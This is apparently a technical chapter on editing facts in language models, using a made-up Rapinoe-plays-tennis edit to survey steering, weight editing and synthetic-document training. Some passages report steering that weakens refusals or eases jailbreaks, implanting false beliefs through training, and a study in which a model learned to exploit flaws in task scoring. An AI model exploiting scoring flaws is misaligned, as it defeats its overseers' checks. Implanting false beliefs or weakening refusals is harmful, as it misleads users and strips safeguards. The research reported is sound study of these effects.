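Most of the scores so far come from answers only a few words long. But a user who asks an edited model about Megan Rapinoe may get several paragraphs, and the edit has to hold throughout without damaging anything else. The table lists five failures to look for.

| Failure | Sign | Likely cause | First remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old fact returns | The text calls her a tennis player, then describes her World Cup goal | The hook missed a later mention of her | Apply the edit at every mention, including surnames and pronouns |
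| The gate makes a mistake | "Pinoe" still plays soccer, or her sister now plays tennis | The gate responds to wording, not identity | Choose the threshold using a list of aliases and namesakes |
| Linked facts contradict the edit | She plays tennis, and FIFA governs her sport | The edit changed one answer and not its consequences | Include the consequences when building the edit |
| The text becomes repetitive | "tennis tennis tennis" | The edit pushes hidden states too far | Lower the strength or edit fewer tokens |
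| Unrelated skills fall | Worse arithmetic, or weaker safeguards | The vector carries other features, or the gate opens too often | Tighten the gate, then rebuild the vector |

Several causes can produce the same sign, so the software should log when the gate opens and at which tokens the hook acts. An editor can then narrow down the cause of a bad answer in five steps, comparing several answers at each:

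1. Run the unedited model on the same prompt. If it makes the same mistake, the edit isn't to blame.
2. Find the token where the mistake begins and check the log. If the gate was shut, changing the vector or its strength won't help.
3. If the gate was open, halve the strength. If the new fact survives and the mistake disappears, the edit was too strong.
4. Substitute a random vector of the same length. If the damage remains, it comes from the size of the push and not its direction.
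5. Remove the hook and state the new fact in the prompt. If the linked facts are still wrong, the model may be unable to work them out from any source.

### The old fact returns

Suppose an edited model writes "tennis" 98 percent of the time when Rapinoe's sport comes up. If the mentions were independent, an answer that mentioned her sport ten times would have an 82 percent chance of never saying soccer, and one that mentioned it thirty times would have only a 55 percent chance. In practice, earlier mentions affect later ones. A first sentence about tennis makes later sentences more likely to agree, but one slip back to soccer can make further slips more likely.

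*Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) reports that short tests miss problems of this kind. The standard ones didn't reveal that ROME tended to change many more of the surrounding facts than fine-tuning did. According to the paper, some edits should change other facts, but an edited model's passages should at least not contradict one another.

The hook's timing matters as much as what it adds. In *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), steering only the first few tokens of a reply kept most of the control over whether OLMo 3 7B refused harmful requests, and reduced general ability less than steering throughout. In one example, editing the last token of the prompt made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) proposes a steering strength that starts high and decays as the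 model writes. Both methods suit refusals, because the model continues a refusal on its own once it has begun. They look riskier for a biography, because the model may revert to the stored fact each time it mentions the sport.

The effects of repeated edits don't necessarily fade or build up. *VERS* (2026) describes steering a model at about 36 paragraph breaks in each long answer to stop it from expressing doubt. The edit removed at least 99 percent of detected doubt at every position up to the fiftieth paragraph, and repetition fell as the answer went on. But the paper also cites work in which editing every token made the output incoherent after a few turns of conversation. An editor could therefore try editing only where Rapinoe's name appears before trying to edit every token.

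### Models that correct themselves

Some models correct their own answers while the edit is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday subjects while boosting an unrelated SAE feature at every generated token. With a feature for body positions active, Llama 3.3 70B began an explanation of probability by discussing standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation, apart from a stray reference to optics.

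Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4 percent of its steered answers and improved in 3.8 percent. The four smaller models improved in less than 1 percent, and no model restarted in any of the 7,892 answers generated without steering. Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop and get back on track whenever it went off topic raised its restart rate to 31.7 percent. A system prompt that tells an assistant to check its work might therefore make a fact edit less reliable.

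The restarts seem to depend largely on the text already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening to continue, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did. A sentence about Rapinoe's tennis career is on topic, so it may trigger fewer corrections than text about body positions in an answer about probability. But the experiment counted only explicit restarts, and a model could drift back to soccer without one.

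### Reasoning models

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives the original fact more chances to reappear. Few tests of fact editing use such models, and the ones below replace facts by editing weights or training the model further, not by steering hidden states.

*CRANE* (2026) examines weight edits in reasoning models that accept images. When the new fact contradicted the image, the written reasoning sometimes rejected the fact, even though the edit was stored correctly. Standard scores missed this because they don't cover the reasoning. The contrary evidence came from an image, not from the model's memory, so the result only suggests that something similar could happen in the Rapinoe example.

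Longer reasoning doesn't always undo an implanted fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained Qwen3-32B on documents that asserted false claims, such as that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F. They then prompted the model to examine its knowledge critically, with up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning. None of their four ways of lengthening the reasoning consistently weakened the false beliefs. In one transcript, the model's reasoning mentioned that 350°F is common advice, but its answer was still 450°F. If the model reached an answer early in its reasoning, that answer rarely changed.

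A steered fact could be much weaker than those beliefs, which came from extensive training. A test of the Rapinoe edit should score the reasoning and the final answer separately, and record any case where the reasoning relies on soccer but the answer is still tennis. After a privacy edit, the reasoning may reveal information that the answer leaves out.

Reasoning models also seem easier to damage. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), most weight-editing methods reduced accuracy on reasoning tests to almost zero after 100 edits. AlphaEdit, which uses a projection like Nullify's to keep its weight changes from affecting existing knowledge, reduced accuracy less.

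### Aliases, namesakes and rare names

A gate that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong most of the times it opens when few prompts concern its target. Suppose 1 in 1,000 prompts concerns Rapinoe, and the gate opens on 95 percent of those and on 1 percent of all others, about the rate at which GUARD-IT's gate opened on unrelated questions. Out of 100,000 prompts, it opens correctly 95 times and wrongly 999 times. More than nine in ten edits would then affect answers to prompts that aren't about her. An editor should therefore estimate how common the target is in real use before choosing a threshold.

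The closest thing to a large test of namesakes is in *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 concepts for Gemma 2 models. Its detection test includes passages that use a related word in a different sense, which a good detector should ignore. The score is the probability that a detector ranks a passage containing the concept above one without it. A detector based on the difference between average hidden states scored 0.94, compared with 0.91 for a classifier that only counted words.

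The small gap is partly due to the data, because a language model wrote the passages and may have favoured certain words. The gap is still a reason to compare any gate with a simple word search. Neither method is likely to separate Megan from Rachael Rapinoe when a prompt gives only the surname and mentions soccer. A safer gate would leave such prompts unedited or have the model respond with a question about which person the user means.

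### Linked facts that contradict the edit

An edit is more likely to produce contradictions if the model doesn't incorporate the new fact into the rest of its computation. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a direct test that added a vector at one layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving every other change in place. If the layers in between had turned the edit into a separate representation, its effect would have survived the subtraction.

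In all fourteen cases, the steering effect disappeared when the vector was removed, unless the removal came late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The tasks involved words rather than facts about people, but the same test would suit the Rapinoe edit. If "tennis" disappears as soon as a later hook removes the vector, the model has probably not begun to treat her as a tennis player.

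Weight editing has a similar problem, which Jeong and colleagues traced to new facts being stored apart from related knowledge. *ACE* (2025) addresses this for questions that need several steps by editing both the intermediate step, such as the sport that links an athlete to a country, and the final answer. When the experimenters masked the edit to the final step, the signal for the answer fell by over 40 percent while the intermediate step stayed intact, which suggests that the model does carry the new fact from one step to the next.

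Another remedy is to edit each linked fact separately, so that Rapinoe gets a new sport, governing body, tour and playing style. Because these edits all concern one name, they can interfere with each other. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) introduces a weight-editing method designed for many facts about the same subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, its overall score fell from 67.3 percent after 20 consecutive edits to 59.2 percent after 40, and a full biography can easily contain more than 40 facts.

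### Repetition at high strength

Training exposes a model's layers to a limited range of hidden states. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats the loss of ability under steering as a penalty that grows as the edit pushes a state away from this range. The penalty rises slowly when the steering vector points along the range and quickly when it points away from it, so two vectors of equal length can reduce the model's ability by very different amounts.

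In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues found that raising the steering strength made replies less relevant to the user's request under every steering method. When they steered earlier layers, the concept first became more prominent and then less so, because the text was breaking down. McKenzie and colleagues also found that answers became repetitive at high strengths.

It is hard to predict from average results when steering will ruin a model's text. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), which covers edits to verb tense and aspect, reports only small rises in prediction error overall, but text quality collapsed in one task with one Qwen model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that the newer Qwen3.6-27B wrote less coherent text as uniform steering got stronger, and that methods that adjust the steering reduced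 coherence less.

Besides lowering the strength of an edit, an editor can rescale each edited state to its original length, as GUARD-IT does. Generation settings also need checking. McKenzie and colleagues used a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse recent words. The penalty makes the text more readable, but it can also hide repetition, the clearest sign that an edit is too strong.

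### Unrelated skills and safeguards

General-knowledge tests are a poor way to detect side effects. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026), steering typically changed scores on MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, by less than 5 percent, but it made some models easier to jailbreak.

Side effects also differ between models. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that steering a model's refusals affected many other behaviours, with side effects ranging from severe in Llama 3.1 8B to negligible in Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering to reduce invented facts usually had few side effects, but one variant caused large changes in two models' political views and implicit bias. These results matter most for privacy edits that work by triggering refusal.

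*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open models. Similarity between steering vectors predicted these side effects poorly, explaining at most 23 percent of the pattern. Steering behaviour A could even strengthen B while steering B weakened A. A trained forecaster ranked the effects much better, so an editor could use it to decide which tests to run first.

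*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) describes choosing a strength that keeps scores on a protected set of benchmarks above a minimum. Settings that pass could still damage abilities those benchmarks don't measure, so the final check needs some tests that weren't used to choose the strength. Ideally, these tests come from the work the model will actually do and are run both normally and with the gate forced open.

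### Prompts that move the wrong way

Steering can work on average and still have the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts. Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found this opposite effect on almost half the inputs in many of their datasets. Some of the variation came from irrelevant biases, such as the model's tendency to answer "A" rather than "B". According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both of the chat models tested, and vectors generalised best when the model already tended towards the intended behaviour. A vector meant to make a model deny Rapinoe's soccer career may therefore generalise less well, because the model strongly tends to affirm it.

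Those results came from 2023 models answering multiple-choice questions, but later work found similar variation. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tried several wordings of the training prompts. Every wording raised the average effect, but 29 to 43 percent of samples still moved in the wrong direction.

They also found that the steering vector worked better when the differences it averaged, one from each pair of training prompts, pointed in similar directions. Before building a "soccer to tennis" vector from pairs of athletes, an editor can quickly compute the mean cosine similarity between these differences. A low value suggests that the pairs differ in many ways besides sport.

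Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan (2026), in *Steering by Influence*, attribute such failures partly to averages that pick up unrelated concepts and depend too much on a few tokens. They give more weight to the examples that most influence how the model expresses the concept. This improved steering while largely preserving the model's general ability. They tested it on toxicity, objects and truthfulness, but not on facts about people.

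### Steering against a prompt

*AxBench* also compares steering with simpler ways of getting a concept into a reply. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it answers the request and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Prompting averaged 0.89 and the best fine-tuning method 0.74. Wu and colleagues' own steering method, which trains its vector, averaged 0.54. Steering with a plain difference between average states averaged 0.24, and steering with SAE features averaged 0.17.

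Even the better-labelled SAE features in *Steering LLMs?* performed worse than prompting. But the paper fairly points out that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow prompts.

Newer steering methods can outperform prompting at expressing the target concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 steering methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 15 measures. The table shows part of the results for Gemma 2 2B. Each cell gives the change for English prompts and then the average for four other languages, on the same scale of 0 to 2. A-PSR learns a steering vector for every layer and adjusts its strength at each token.

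| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly, but its replies strayed further from the request. No steering method achieved more than the prompt without also doing more harm on a combined measure of eleven side effects, in either this model or the 9-billion-parameter version. The simplest method worked as well in other languages as in English but did roughly twice as much damage in them. An edit that still makes the model say "tennis" in Spanish may therefore also make its Spanish much worse.

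These benchmarks ask a model to bring a concept into replies about something else, so some loss of relevance is built into the task. The Rapinoe edit is hard because the model already stores a fact that contradicts the new one, and these benchmarks include no such conflict. REMEDI beat the prompt at overriding stored facts in older models. The results still show that a steering edit should have to beat a well-written prompt on side effects as well as on success. Both models in the comparison date from 2024.

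### Weight editing over thousands of edits

A company that corrects facts one at a time will eventually make thousands of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B. When the edits were made one after another, the editing methods MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed within about 2,000. The model still worked when all 10,000 were made at once, so the number of facts alone didn't cause the failures.

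The reason lies in how each new change takes account of the earlier ones. For a batch of edits, the best change to the weight matrix is roughly

Δ = BA⁻¹

where A combines the keys of the edited facts with those of knowledge to preserve, and B combines the corrections. Older sequential methods compute each change without the earlier keys. Liu and colleagues keep a running copy of A and update it with each edit, which in exact arithmetic gives the same weights as editing everything together.

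They also prove limits on how large the weights can become after t edits. The limit grows in proportion to t for methods that ignore earlier edits, and with 1 + log t for methods that only protect earlier keys. It stays constant for the new method. Between the first edit and the ten-thousandth, t increases 10,000-fold and 1 + log t increases about tenfold. The proof assumes that keys and corrections stay limited in size, which stops being true when a model nears collapse.

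With the new method, Qwen3-8B gave 99 percent of the new CounterFact answers after 1,000 edits and 91 percent after 10,000, and its MMLU score fell only from 72.5 to 70.5. Between 1,000 and 10,000 edits, success on paraphrases fell from 54 to 49 percent, and the score for leaving unrelated answers unchanged fell from 11 to 9 percent. The table has no figure for the unedited model, so how much the edits lowered the score on unrelated answers is unclear. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* showed that an unedited model can fail such tests too.

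Others have reached similar numbers of edits with different methods. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, stop each edit before it overfits and limit the growth of the weights. They made 10,000 edits without lowering performance on other tasks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, protect the directions that matter most in the original weight matrices, and they tested up to 20,000 edits. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) attributes the stability of two other methods to the way they normalise their updates, because removing that step caused immediate collapse. Weight editing therefore no longer necessarily ruins a model after a few thousand edits. It is less clear whether the model can reason with so many new facts.

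### Fine-tuning on synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates how a model first learned its facts. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where the new claim is true, and the target model trains on them. For Rapinoe, the documents might include match reports, interviews and tennis rankings. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents per fact, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages to keep the model from bringing up the fact everywhere.

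They compared this with AlphaEdit and with the best of 20 persuasive system prompts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. The tests covered three aspects of what they call belief depth:

- **Generality:** whether the model uses the claim in tasks that never mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven after learning the false baking temperature.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps the claim when told to doubt it, or when a second model argues against it for four turns.
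- **Internal representation:** whether a classifier trained on hidden states treats the claim as true.

AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim without producing a coherent belief. This may be partly because the researchers had to break detailed stories into single-sentence edits. Prompted models used the claim widely but often gave it up under pressure. Models trained on documents usually defended it, sometimes citing details from the documents.

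The plausibility of an implanted belief strongly affected how well it held up. Beliefs that contradicted basic science were fragile. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it in physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text. A stricter classifier could distinguish all but the most plausible implanted falsehoods from real knowledge. The false claim that Rapinoe had a tennis career is consistent with basic science, but it contradicts far more training text than a claim about an obscure event would, so it would probably be harder to implant than the recent-news examples.

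This training has side effects that standard tests miss. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked models whether various things were real or fictional. Models trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling the two apart, although their scores on three capability benchmarks barely changed. Implanting a belief deeply also does not always change behaviour as intended. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described exploiting flaws in a task's scoring as compatible with good behaviour. The model still learned wider misbehaviour when it learned to exploit such flaws.

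Sutradhar and Roger tried to avoid a new training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B once on documents about thousands of facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. They then put new false facts in the tag. On simple questions, the trained model acted on a new fact without mentioning the tag 86 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the original model. The original model often followed the fact too but said where it came from, which counted as a failure. The trained model was still easier to argue out of a fact than a model trained on documents about that fact alone.

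### Choosing between the methods

Retrieval is the other main alternative. The software keeps corrected facts in a database and adds the relevant one to the prompt, so updating or deleting a fact is easy. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also trains the model to reason from the supplied fact before it answers, which should help with linked facts. But the search still has to match "the author of *One Life*" to Rapinoe, which is much the same problem a gate has.

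| Approach | Permanence | Access | Number of edits | Depth | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt or retrieval | While the text is in the prompt | Ordinary use | Large, if the search finds the right fact | Used widely, often dropped under challenge | Small, unless the search adds a wrong fact |
| Representation editing | While the hook runs | The running model | Usually one; BaFT kept half to two-thirds of 1,000 | Passes short doubt prompts; no comparable test of depth | Grows with strength and with the gate's mistakes |
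| Weight editing | Permanent | The weights | 10,000 or more with recent methods | Often a single aspect of the fact | Collapse with older methods, much less with recent ones |
| Synthetic documents | Permanent | The weights or a training service | Usually one per model; 40 in one test | Greatest, except for implausible claims | A weaker sense of what is real |

Retrieval or a prompt is the sensible default for a fact that has to change today and may change again. Synthetic documents suit an experimenter who needs a model to act consistently on one false belief. Representation editing makes the most sense when someone controls the model, wants to switch the change on and off, and has found that a prompt fails.

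None of these methods reliably erases the old fact, which can resurface after either a weight edit or a suppression edit. People with access to the weights have more ways to recover it. If someone asks a company to delete their address from a model, the fact that the model doesn't state it afterward doesn't prove that the address is gone.
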